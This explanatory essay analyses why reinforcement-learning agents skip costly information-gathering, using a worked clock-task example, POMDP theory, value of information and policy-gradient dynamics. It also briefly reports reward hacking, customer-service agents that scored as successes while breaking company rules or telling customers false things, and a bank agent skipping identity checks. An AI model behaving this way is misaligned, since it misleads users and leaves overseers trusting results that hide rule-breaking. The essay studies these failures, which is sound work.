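# Why reinforcement-learning agents skip costly information-gathering actions

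## The problem, illustrated by an agent that can look at a clock

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system to make decisions by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score, called the reward, which an algorithm uses to adjust the system so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more common. In many applications the reward depends only on the final result, such as whether the program won the game or gave the right answer. This kind of training can produce a system that acts without first gathering information it could easily have obtained. A program with a deadline may start a long computation without checking how much time remains. A medical chatbot may name a disease without asking the patient any useful questions.

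Skipping the check is sometimes a failure of training. But checking takes time or other resources, and in some situations the best possible agent would skip it too. To tell these cases apart, we need some vocabulary and an example small enough to work out by hand.

### Agents, returns and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey, calls the decision-maker the "agent" and everything it interacts with the "environment". At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, that turns what it has observed so far into its next action. An episode is one run from a starting situation to an end, after which the environment resets. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, and training aims for a policy that maximizes the expected return, meaning the average return over many episodes.

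Many algorithms also multiply each reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step that passes before the reward arrives. In Murphy's example the discount factor is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that gets there in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. An agent that spends two extra steps reading a sign therefore loses about 0.02 through discounting, even if there is no separate penalty for reading it.

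An agent with a sparse terminal reward receives it only at the end of an episode, for the final result. Every action the agent took, useful or useless, is credited with that same reward.

An information-gathering action, such as looking at a clock or asking a question, is one whose main effect is to reveal something about the situation. Few actions have only that effect. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998), Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra point out that a robot that stops to ask questions also arrives later, and that a robot that drives forward and crashes also learns that it was in a dead end.

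### The clock task

An agent has to do one of two jobs before a deadline. The quick job can always be finished in time and gives a reward of 0.6. The long job gives a reward of 1 if there is time for it and 0 otherwise, and the probability that there is time is 0.5. Before choosing, the agent may read a clock that is always correct. Reading it subtracts 0.05 from the final reward, so the agent still receives a single number at the end.

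An episode therefore lasts at most two steps. The clock task uses a discount factor of 1 (no discounting). Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) note in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that this is acceptable when episodes have a fixed maximum length, because the return cannot grow without bound.

Three policies matter most:

| Policy | Return if there is time | Return if there is not | Expected return |
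|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the quick job | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always take the long job | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Read the clock, then take the long job only if it fits | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Reading the clock and choosing correctly earns 0.15 more on average than always taking the quick job. The whole advantage comes from the half of episodes in which time is not short. When time is short, the quick job is the right choice anyway, so the agent takes the penalty for looking and gains nothing. Looking also helps only if the agent acts on what it sees. An agent that reads the clock and then takes the quick job regardless earns 0.55.

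The time remaining is part of the environment's state, but the agent does not see it. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which specifies the possible states, the actions, how each action affects the state, the rewards, and the probability of each observation. Pardo and colleagues apply this model to time limits and note that states differing only in the time left look identical to an agent with no information about it.

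An agent in a POMDP does best to act on its belief, the probabilities it assigns to the possible hidden states given what it has observed. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a correctly computed belief contains everything from the agent's past that is relevant to the present state. In the clock task, the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that there is time, and looking at the clock changes it to 1 or 0.

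The tiger problem is similar to the clock task. An agent stands before two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. It receives a reward of 10 for opening the prize door and −100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen, which has a reward of −1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening a door at random has an expected return of −45. If the game goes on indefinitely, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the required margin rises to five. The clock task is simpler because one look is enough, but it also has a fallback that the tiger problem lacks, since an agent that earns 0.6 without looking seems respectable, while one that earns −45 per door is clearly unsatisfactory.

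Exact beliefs and the policies that go with them take far too much computation for problems of realistic size. A common substitute is a neural network with some memory of past observations. Murphy remarks that such networks often work well but typically do not plan information-gathering actions, because they have no explicit representation of uncertainty. Information gathering can still arise through meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks and learns how to adapt to a new one.

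The clock in this example is realistic enough. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) observes that a language model has no internal clock and can only infer the time from its context, although the software around it can usually supply a clock on request. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models a timer and a tight time budget for mathematics problems. GPT-5.1 used the timer on 8% of the problems and finished 34% in time.

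### How an agent learns from its returns

The agent does not initially know the numbers in the table. It has to learn good behaviour from episodes, and there are two main ways to do this.

Q-learning keeps an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the return to expect from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the algorithm moves the estimate a little toward the reward that just arrived plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, s′:

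Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and η is a small number that sets the size of the move. For the clock task, the finished estimates at the start of an episode would be 0.6 for the quick job, 0.5 for the long job and 0.75 for reading the clock. After a reading that shows enough time, they would be 0.55 for the quick job and 0.95 for the long one. After a reading that shows too little, they would be 0.55 for the quick job and −0.05 for the long one. The 0.75 is the average of 0.95 and 0.55, the higher estimates after each reading, so the estimate for reading the clock is correct only once the agent has learned what to do with each reading.

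An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never try the others often enough to discover that an estimate is wrong. The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. If ε is 0.1 and there are three actions, an agent that favours the quick job will read the clock in about 3% of its episodes.

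Policy-gradient methods represent the policy as a function, usually a neural network, that gives each action a probability, and they adjust that function directly. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes and changes the function's parameters to raise the expected return. In practice, this makes actions from the better episodes more probable and actions from the worse ones less probable. Murphy notes that for many common kinds of policy these methods provably converge to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, although a quite different policy would earn more. Such a method could plausibly converge to always taking the quick job.

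### Two explanations for an agent that never looks

Suppose that after a long training run the agent always takes the quick job, never checks the clock, and earns 0.6. Why would it settle on this policy?

Perhaps the agent is right to skip the reading, because the numbers in its environment differ from the ones above. If a reading reduced the reward by 0.25, the policy that reads and chooses correctly would earn 0.55, and the agent would do better not to read. Skipping is also better with a quick job whose reward is 0.95, since reading yields 0.925 and not reading yields 0.95. A check is worthwhile only if the information adds more expected reward than the check takes away.

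Or the numbers are as stated and 0.75 was achievable, but training did not reach it. The agent is following a shortcut policy only in this case. Such a policy earns decent reward without obtaining or using information that a better policy would use.

Both agents take the quick job in every episode, so observing them won't distinguish them. The difference is whether a better policy exists in their environment. To establish that, someone has to calculate the best achievable return or produce an agent that earns more.

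*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), which compares a language model's behaviour before and after reinforcement learning, contains an example of each situation. Checking is worthwhile in a stock-keeping task with eight items and seven periods. The untrained model identifies one item that will become very valuable later and starts filling the shelf at once. It can then no longer afford that item, and scores 0. The trained model probes all eight items first, works out a schedule and scores 1.

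In a second task, the model pays to inspect candidates before choosing one. Both versions find the same leading candidate, worth 93.29, within the first few inspections. The untrained model inspects all 14, spends 134 and ends at −40.71. The trained model stops after eight, spends 27 and ends at 66.29. The six extra inspections cost 107 and did not change the choice. That is known only in hindsight, but the trained model's own reasoning gives a better argument for stopping: only a dramatically better candidate could have repaid more searching. Training led to more checking in the first task and less in this one, so reward-based training has no built-in bias against looking, at least on these two examples.

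A shortcut policy is also easy to confuse with reward hacking, a better-known failure. In reward hacking, as Murphy describes it, the designer has specified the wrong reward, and the agent earns plenty of it by doing something the designer did not want. The stock example is an agent rewarded for making paper clips that converts the whole world into a paper-clip factory. In the clock task, the reward is correct, because the designer wants the agent to read the clock and choose correctly, and that policy earns the most reward. The always-quick agent earns less than it could, so a better optimiser would fix the shortcut, though it would make reward hacking worse.

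The reward itself is at fault when the designer values the check for its own sake but the reward leaves it out. A bank may want its agent to confirm the caller's identity on every call, even though the vast majority of callers are genuine. If the reward counts only completed calls, an agent that skips the confirmation may well earn the most reward.

### What an average score can hide

Skipping the clock doesn't always lead to a poor score, so the problem can be hard to notice from average scores alone. If the clock task is changed so that there is time for the long job in 90% of episodes, an agent that always takes the long job earns 0.9 on average, and an agent that reads the clock first earns 0.91. When time is short in half of the episodes, as in the original task, the first agent's average drops to 0.5, while the second still earns 0.75.

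A test that scores only the result cannot detect a skipped check when the result is correct. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs of three language models on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In 27% to 78% of the reported successes, depending on the model and the type of task, the agent had committed a violation, such as breaking the company's rules or giving the customer false information. The share that involves a skipped check is presumably smaller, since the paper counts many kinds of violation.

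The same gap can appear during training. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models on tasks that require asking questions before answering, such as questioning a patient before making a diagnosis, and rewarded only the outcome. The reward rose during training, but the models' questions became no more informative, and in some cases less so.

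## When checking is worth its cost

An agent should read the clock only if the value of information exceeds the cost. The value of information is the expected reward of the best policy that has the information, minus that of the best policy without it, before the cost of getting it. Write R for the reward, a for the agent's choice and o for what it might observe. Then

value of information = E_o [ max_a E(R | a, o) ] − max_a E(R | a)

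An agent with the information can pick the best action for each observation o, and its expected value is the average over every o it might see. Without the information, it has to pick one action for all cases. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) applied the difference between these expected values to a company bidding for a contract, which would like to know the lowest competing bid.

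### The clock task at different odds

Let p be the probability that there is enough time for the long job. Without a reading, the agent can have 0.6 for certain or an average of p, and it takes whichever is larger. With a free reading it earns 1 when there is time and 0.6 when there is not, which averages 0.6 + 0.4p. The value of information is therefore

- 0.4p, if p is at most 0.6
- 0.6(1 − p), if p is at least 0.6

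Without the reading, the agent would take the quick job when p is low, so it gains 0.4 each time the reading shows there is time for the long job. When p is high, it would gamble on the long job, so it gains 0.6 each time the reading helps it avoid a failure. The two formulas meet at p = 0.6, where the reading's value peaks at 0.24. The peak is at 0.6 rather than 0.5, where the agent is most uncertain about the time, because at 0.6 it is most uncertain about which job to take.

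| p | Best without reading | With a free reading | Value of information | Net gain at a cost of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

With a penalty of 0.05 for reading the clock, reading it is worthwhile only when p is between 0.125 and about 0.917. Outside that range, the correct policy is never to look. For example, an agent is right to ignore the clock if time is short in only 5% of its training episodes.

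If the quick job has reward q instead of 0.6, the same derivation shows that the value of a reading peaks at q(1 − q), when p = q. This peak is never more than 0.25, so in any task of this form, a reading that costs more than a quarter of the long job's reward isn't worth taking, whatever p is.

### Free information and its conditions

None of the values in the table is negative before the cost comes off. This is a general result, usually credited to I. J. Good's "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967): free information cannot lower an ideal agent's expected reward. The proof is short. Once the agent has seen o, the best action for o does at least as well as any action it could have fixed in advance. That holds for every o, so it also holds on average:

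Σ_o P(o) · max_a E(R | a, o) ≥ max_a Σ_o P(o) · E(R | a, o) = max_a E(R | a)

The two sides are equal when no possible observation would give the agent a reason to change its choice. Frank Ramsey had proved the result before Good, in an unpublished note that appeared in print as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds another forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

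The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected reward and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. It also assumes that looking has no cost of any kind, including lost time, and doesn't change the facts on which success depends. A philosophical essay, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and attributes the error to presuppositions in the proof. In the clock task, the theorem fails if a supervisor cancels the long job whenever she catches the agent checking the time. At p = 0.9, an agent that looks can then earn at most 0.6, while one that doesn't look earns 0.9.

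However, the evidence does not have to make the agent certain of anything. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to evidence that only shifts an agent's probabilities, such as a glimpse of a clock face in poor light.

Unlike an ideal agent, a reinforcement learner can be hurt by free information if it has not yet learned how to use it. For example, at p = 0.5, an agent that reads a free clock and then picks a job at random averages 0.55, less than it would get by always taking the quick job. Learners often do work out how to use the information. In *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues, 2021), agents trained to balance a pole measured its state at every step when measuring was free, and at every other step when each measurement reduced their reward.

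### When a reading takes time

Now suppose reading has no fee but delays the final reward by one step, and the agent discounts rewards by a factor γ per step. At p = 0.5, reading first is worth 0.8γ and the quick job is worth 0.6, so reading first is better only if γ exceeds 0.75. Discount factors in practice are usually much closer to 1. At 0.99, the agent could take 28 steps to reach the clock and still do slightly better by reading it; at 0.9, it could take only two. When the agent has less to learn, at p = 0.1 or p = 0.9, even a one-step delay is worthwhile only if γ exceeds about 0.94.

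A reading can also use up the time it measures. Suppose there is no fee or discounting, but when the clock shows enough time, the long job succeeds only with probability s because the reading itself took time. The quick job still fits. At p = 0.5, an agent that reads the clock and takes the long job when the clock shows enough time earns 0.5s + 0.3 on average, which beats the quick job's 0.6 only if s exceeds 0.6. The threshold equals the quick job's reward because reading helps only if the long job is then the better choice. Otherwise, the agent takes the quick job whatever the clock shows.

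With the 0.05 fee restored, s must exceed 0.7. With p = 0.9 and no fee, s must exceed about 0.93, because the agent is now risking a long job that would probably have succeeded.

The same calculation applies to an unreliable clock. At p = 0.5, a clock that is right with probability s also gives the agent an expected reward of 0.5s + 0.3 when it follows the reading. A clock that is right 60% of the time adds nothing to the expected reward, even though it carries some information about the time. If reading the clock lowers the reward by 0.05, the clock has to be right more than 70% of the time to be worth reading.

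### Planning over beliefs

The clock task allows one look and then one choice. In longer problems an agent may look several times, or act a little and look again, and the value of an observation depends on everything it might do later. The standard approach treats the agent's belief as the state and computes the value of each belief. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives the equation that an optimal policy satisfies, which in slightly simplified notation is

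V(b) = max_a [ R(b, a) + γ · Σ_o P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ]

Here R(b, a) is the immediate reward the agent expects from action a under belief b, and b′ is the belief it gets by updating b with Bayes' rule after taking a and observing o.

For the clock task, the calculation works backwards from the choice the agent makes after reading the clock. An agent that knows there is time can earn 1, and one that knows there isn't can earn 0.6. At a belief of 0.5 that there is time, reading is therefore worth −0.05 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, the same as before. The equation has no bonus for learning things, so the value of reading comes entirely from the better choice that follows.

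A graph of the best reward available without reading against p shows the value of the reading. The graph is flat at 0.6 until p = 0.6, then rises in a straight line to 1, so between its ends it lies below the straight line joining them. A perfect reading moves the agent's belief to p = 0 or p = 1, so the agent's average reward lies on that line. The vertical gap between the line and the graph is the value of information. Optimal value functions in POMDPs are always convex like this one, which is Good's theorem in another form. An observation spreads the agent's belief out around its starting point, and on a convex curve this can't lower the average reward.

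Exact planning is slow because the number of candidate plans can grow exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead. Kaelbling and colleagues found their exact algorithm impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. Later methods handle much larger problems, partly by considering only beliefs the agent could reach.

### How long to listen for the tiger

The tiger problem shows what this kind of planning adds. If the agent has one action left, it should open a door only when it is at least 90% sure which one is safe, and otherwise listen. At 90%, the prize of 10 and the penalty of 100 average out to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as listening. But as *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) points out, listening on the last step gives the agent no useful information, since there is no later choice to inform. The agent listens only because opening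 a door would have a worse expected reward.

With more steps left, listening becomes worthwhile, but one listen is not enough. After one growl the agent is 85% sure, and opening a door has an expected reward of −6.5. After two growls from the same side it is 97% sure, and the expected reward rises to about 6.7. In a three-step game, an agent that listens twice, opens a door if the growls agree and otherwise listens again earns 2.72 on average. A deaf agent can do no better than −3, which it gets by listening three times. The first listen is worthwhile only because a second can follow it, so a planner that valued each observation only by its effect on the next choice would assign the first listen no value.

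### QMDP, a planner that expects to know everything soon

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a much cheaper approximation called QMDP. The planner first solves the problem as if the agent could always see the true state s, which gives a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. It then averages those values over the agent's actual belief and picks the action with the highest average:

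Q(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) · Q(s, a)

This average accounts for the agent's present uncertainty, but the values being averaged are calculated as if the agent will see everything from the next step on. This amounts to assuming that all uncertainty disappears after one action, whichever action the agent takes.

This does no harm on the original clock task. If there is time, QMDP values the quick job at 0.6, the long job at 1 and reading the clock at 0.95. If there isn't, the values are 0.6, 0 and 0.55. At a belief of 0.5, the averages are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.75, so the agent reads the clock, and 0.75 is the correct value for reading it. QMDP gets this right by luck, because a perfect clock removes all uncertainty about whether there is time, and QMDP assumes every action does that.

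If the clock has stopped, reading it tells the agent nothing useful. Reading it and then taking the quick job earns 0.55, but QMDP still values the reading at 0.75. If the clock works but the agent can also wait, at no cost and without using any time, QMDP values waiting at 0.8 because it assumes the agent will know the time afterwards. The agent therefore waits instead of reading the clock. Waiting leaves its belief at 0.5, so it waits again and never does either job. In this sense, QMDP gives information-gathering no value, because it assumes the agent will have the same information after every action, including those that don't provide it.

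*Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example. An agent must guess which of two equally likely states it is in, for a reward of 1 if it is right. It can also wait, which gives it no information and has a 20% chance of switching the state. Its best option is to guess, for an expected reward of 0.5, but QMDP gives waiting a value of γ, which is at least 0.9 here. A tighter approximation, which assumes the agent learns the state one step late, still gives waiting a value of 0.8γ.

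Descriptions of this flaw sometimes overstate it. Spaan writes that QMDP policies "will not take informative actions", yet QMDP does listen on the tiger problem. At even odds, listening carries a penalty of 1 and opening a door an average penalty of 45, and QMDP assigns the same future value to both. It therefore keeps listening until the agent is 90% sure. At 85% accuracy, this takes a lead of two growls (two more from one door than from the other), which matches the optimal policy exactly. At 65% accuracy, QMDP opens a door at a lead of four growls, when the agent is about 92% sure, whereas the optimal policy waits for five because listening again still has a higher expected return. If the agent could also stand still without penalty, QMDP would choose that over listening and never open a door. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) more accurately says that such planners have no motivation to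 gain information. They may gain some anyway, but *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls any resulting drop in uncertainty "merely incidental".

The same optimism makes these approximations useful as upper bounds. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes that the value of the fully observable problem is never below the true value of the POMDP, and it is far easier to compute. In the original clock task, an agent that always knew the time would average 0.8, and one that always takes the quick job earns 0.6, so no check could be worth more than 0.2. If every available check lowers the reward by more than that, the agent is right not to look. If one lowers it by less, whether to look depends on how much that check would reveal.

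Even a planner with the right equation can undervalue a check if its planning time is limited. Some planners estimate the value of each action by simulating many possible futures. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) observes that, with unlimited time, these planners would gather information whenever appropriate. With limited time, they tend to run fewer simulations of information-gathering actions, because such actions delay the reward and their benefit appears only in simulations that happen to include the later actions that use the information.

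## Why training can settle on the shortcut even when checking pays

A planner starts with a model of the task, so it can infer what each clock reading implies about the two jobs. A reinforcement learner has to learn this from its rewards, and until it does, even free information can hurt its performance.

### Reading pays only for an agent that can use the result

In the original clock task, let q now be the probability that the agent picks the right job after reading the clock, whichever reading it gets. The right and wrong jobs earn 0.95 and 0.55 when there is time, and 0.55 and −0.05 when there isn't, so the average return from reading is

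0.5 × [0.95q + 0.55(1 − q)] + 0.5 × [0.55q − 0.05(1 − q)] = 0.25 + 0.5q

A perfect reader (q = 1) earns 0.75, as before. Reading earns more than the quick job's 0.6 only if q exceeds 0.7. An untrained agent that picks a job at random after reading has q = 0.5 and earns only 0.5, so training makes it read less often. Reading less is the right adjustment for the agent's current skill, but the agent can improve q only in episodes in which it reads, and it now has fewer of them.

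*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, and *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2024) attributes agents' stopping exploration altogether to the same loop. In the clock task, the loop makes "always take the quick job" a local optimum. The agent's return falls if it reads the clock a little more often without choosing any better, and stays at 0.6 if it would choose better after reading but never reads, so it has to change both behaviors to gain anything.

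An agent may also arrive with a habit, perhaps from earlier training in which the quick job was always best. Suppose it takes the long job only 5% of the time after a reading of "enough time", and always takes the quick job otherwise. Reading then earns

0.5 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.55) + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.56

This is closer to 0.6 than the random chooser gets, because this agent's only mistake is taking the quick job when there was time, which loses 0.4, while taking the long job when there wasn't loses 0.6. Reading becomes worthwhile for this agent once it takes the long job after more than 25% of the "enough time" readings.

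### How often random exploration finds the better policy

An agent that explores at random will sometimes read the clock and then take the long job when there is enough time. For example, suppose an agent uses epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1, has three choices at each step (quick job, long job, read), and prefers the quick job both before and after a reading. It makes each of the other two choices with probability 0.1/3, or 1 in 30. The successful sequence requires a reading (1 in 30), a clock that shows enough time (1 in 2) and the long job (1 in 30), so it occurs about once in 1,800 episodes. Over those episodes the agent reads the clock about 60 times, and nearly all of the readings lead to less reward than the quick job would have given.

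Q-learning moves its estimates gradually, so one success is not enough to get the agent off the shortcut. Suppose that after a reading of "enough time", the estimate for the long job starts at 0, the estimate for the quick job has already settled at 0.55, and each update covers a tenth of the remaining distance. The long job's estimate passes 0.55 on its ninth trial, after some 16,000 episodes. From then on the agent takes the long job after almost every such reading, and the estimate for reading soon passes 0.6. It helps that Q-learning values a reading by the best action that can follow, so random choices after the reading don't lower its estimate. With constant exploration, then, this agent does escape from the shortcut, but it takes a long time for a task with only two steps.

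### How strong the trap is

Policy-gradient methods do count the clumsy choices, which might seem to make the trap permanent. A small calculation tests this. Suppose the agent reads with probability x and otherwise takes the quick job, so that its expected return is

J = 0.6 + x(0.5q − 0.35)

Give x and q a separate parameter each, equal to the log-odds of the probability: ln(x/(1 − x)) for reading and ln(q/(1 − q)) for choosing correctly. Suppose also that the algorithm follows the exact gradient of J, with no sampling error, and uses the same step size for both parameters. The log-odds then change at these rates:

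- reading: x(1 − x)(0.5q − 0.35)
- choosing correctly: 0.5x · q(1 − q)

The second rate is always positive, so the agent's skill never stops improving. The first is negative until q reaches 0.7. Dividing the first by the second, and converting from the log-odds of q to q itself, gives the change in the log-odds of reading for each unit of improvement in q:

(1 − x)(q − 0.7) / [q²(1 − q)²]

The factor x in both rates has cancelled. Setting 1 − x to its maximum of 1 and integrating from q = 0.5 to q = 0.7 gives an upper bound on the total fall in the log-odds of reading: 0.4 × ln(7/3), or about 0.34. The odds of reading therefore drop by at most 29% before they recover. An agent that starts by reading once in 100 episodes falls to about once in 140, then reads more and more often.

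An agent that starts out choosing at random therefore escapes the trap, but slowly. With step size α and one episode per update, it needs about 7.2/α readings to get from q = 0.5 to q = 0.7, however rare they are, and it collects x readings per episode on average. Because x also falls slightly along the way, reaching q = 0.7 takes about 9/(αx) updates, where x is the starting value. Reading returns to its initial frequency after about 20/(αx) updates and becomes the usual choice after about 31/(αx). With α = 0.1 and x = 0.01, these three stages take about 9,000, 20,000 and 31,000 updates; with x = 0.001, they take ten times as many. For the first 20,000 updates in the x = 0.01 case, the average return stays within 0.001 of 0.6, so anyone watching the reward curve would conclude that training had finished.

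The figure of 0.34 also depends on the assumptions. If the parameter for reading has ten times the other's step size, the log-odds can fall by 3.4, which cuts the odds by a factor of about 30. The fall can be far larger if the agent has inherited a habit of usually taking the quick job even after reading "enough time". Let h be the probability that it takes the long job after "enough time", and suppose it always takes the quick job after "too little". Reading then earns 0.55 + 0.2h, and the same derivation gives a total fall equal to the integral of (0.25 − h)/[h²(1 − h)²] from the starting value of h up to 0.25.

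| Long job after "enough time", at the start | Return from reading, at the start | Largest factor by which the odds of reading fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.570 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 0.560 | 18 |
| 2% | 0.554 | 19,000 |
| 1% | 0.552 | 3.6 billion |

The agent with the 5% habit loses only 0.04 by reading, against 0.1 for the random chooser, yet its odds of reading fall much further. Because it rarely tries the long job, it learns very slowly how reading helps, and training keeps discouraging reading in the meantime. It needs about 770/(αx) updates to break even, some 85 times as many as the random chooser. With a 1% habit, the exact gradient still leads to the right policy eventually, but the training would take too long for anyone to run.

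Similar delays occur in simpler problems. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives the general rule for a softmax policy, the standard way to turn one parameter per action into probabilities. Under exact gradients, an action's parameter changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is how much more it earns than the policy's current average. A rare action therefore becomes more likely only slowly, even when it is the best one. An example in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) has three actions with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, it is close to optimal after 100 updates. If it starts with 1%, 5% and 94%, it first moves toward the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

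Those actions have fixed rewards, but the reward for reading a clock depends on what the agent has learned to do next. This is closer to the construction in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021), where the agent faces a chain of decisions and the parameter of the best action at one step keeps dropping until the agent has learned what to do at other steps.

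### What turns a delay into a permanent failure

In practice, algorithms estimate the gradient from sampled episodes, and a sample may contain no readings. If x = 0.001 and each batch has 100 episodes, about 90% of batches have none. Many algorithms compare each episode's reward with the batch average, so a batch without readings leaves the policy unchanged because every episode earned exactly 0.6.

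An algorithm that doesn't subtract an average has a different problem, because it makes whatever the agent just did more likely when the reward is positive, as 0.6 is. In the policy above, each episode with the quick job lowers the log-odds of reading by 0.6αx. The step shrinks along with x, so even an unbroken run of quick jobs reduces x only about as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of episodes. That is slow enough for the agent to read again eventually, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove a result of this kind for bandits, which are tasks with a single choice and a reward, in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the guarantee to any constant step size, showing that plain softmax policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 as long as no two actions have the same average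 reward.

Some faster algorithms lose this protection. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) introduces a "committal rate", which measures how quickly an algorithm becomes certain of an action that it keeps sampling. If the rate is too high, an agent that happens to repeat a mediocre action early on may never try the others again. *Small steps no more* identifies two popular variants that can fail this way, natural and normalized policy gradient, which both rescale the gradient to speed up learning. Sampling can therefore make the shortcut permanent when updates commit too quickly, but it need not do so on its own. The guarantee for the plain method covers only single choices with fixed average rewards, and it does not specify how long learning will take.

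Reducing exploration over time can also keep the agent from finding the profitable sequence. Many training schedules reduce ε so that the finished agent makes few random moves. If ε = 1/t in episode t, the probability of the profitable sequence in that episode is 1/(18t²), and these probabilities add up to only about 0.09 over infinitely many episodes. The agent keeps reading the clock forever, at longer and longer intervals, but most likely never follows "enough time" with the long job. The outcome depends heavily on the schedule, however. If ε instead falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 10,000 episodes, the agent can expect about 185 successes, which is plenty.

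The calculations so far gave each decision its own parameter. A neural network uses the same weights for all its decisions, so an update that favours the quick job at the start of an episode will often favour it after a reading as well. Since the agent rarely reads, most updates come from episodes without a reading, and they can train it to choose the quick job even after a reading, which makes reading not worthwhile. In the extreme case, the network can't vary its choice with the reading at all, and reading never earns more than 0.55. Mei and Osband give an example in which one action earns 10 in one state and −100 in another, and a single parameter sets its probability in both. Policy gradient drives the probability to zero, which is the best this agent can do, although it loses the chance to earn 10. Shared weights can also help. A network that has learned to act on clocks in other tasks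 may begin with q above 0.7, in which case reading is worthwhile from the first episode.

Finally, training may stop before a policy has had time to improve. Mei and Osband measured how much a bad start matters when the amount of training is fixed. They trained a small network to give the same wrong answer to every image of a handwritten digit, for anywhere from 1 to 10,000 steps. Then they gave it 10,000 steps of policy-gradient training with a reward for each correct answer. The longer the bad training had lasted, the more errors the network still made at the end. A modified algorithm, which gives less weight to bad results from improbable actions, ended with about the same error rate however long the bad training had been. The experiment didn't involve information-gathering, but it shows that a network with shared weights can keep an earlier habit through a limited amount of training,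 even when dropping the habit would clearly earn more reward.

### Why a novelty bonus may run out too soon

A common remedy for poor exploration is a novelty bonus, an extra reward for observations the agent has rarely seen. A typical bonus is β/√n for the nth sighting, where β sets its size. This suits a maze, where seeking new observations leads the agent to new places. But a clock in the clock task has only two readings, so the agent soon sees both many times and the bonus shrinks. The agent still lacks practice in choosing a job after checking the clock, and the bonus doesn't help with that because it is the same whichever job the agent takes.

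The bonus can still work indirectly if it keeps the agent reading until q reaches 0.7. At first, each reading earns 0.1 less than the quick job without the bonus, and this gap shrinks as the agent improves. With β = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the agent needs about 72 readings, and the bonus makes up the gap throughout. With a step size of 0.01, it needs about 720, but after about 60 the bonus no longer makes up the gap, and reading again earns less than the quick job. Norman and Clune make a related point about a method whose novelty bonus shrinks to zero during training, noting that the task's own reward can continue to discourage exploration.

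### Imitating a teacher who already knows the time

Because an agent learns to check slowly from rewards, designers can train it to copy an expert instead. This works well when the expert also has to read the clock, because its demonstrations then include both the reading and the right response to it. But designers often give the expert extra information, such as a full map of a building, because that makes a good expert much easier to make.

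Suppose the teacher in the clock task always knows the time, so it never reads the clock. It takes the long job when there is time and the quick job when there isn't, and earns 0.8 on average. The student sees the teacher choose each job half the time but can't tell the cases apart, so the best imitation it can learn is to skip the clock and pick a job at random, which earns only 0.55.

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) call the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the imitation gap. They prove that a student trained in the usual way learns the average of the teacher's policy over all the states that look the same to the student, and more demonstrations don't help. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) derive the same averaging for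 language models and show that the remaining error equals the information the teacher's actions carry about what the student can't see. In the clock task, that information is exactly one bit per episode, whether there is time or not.

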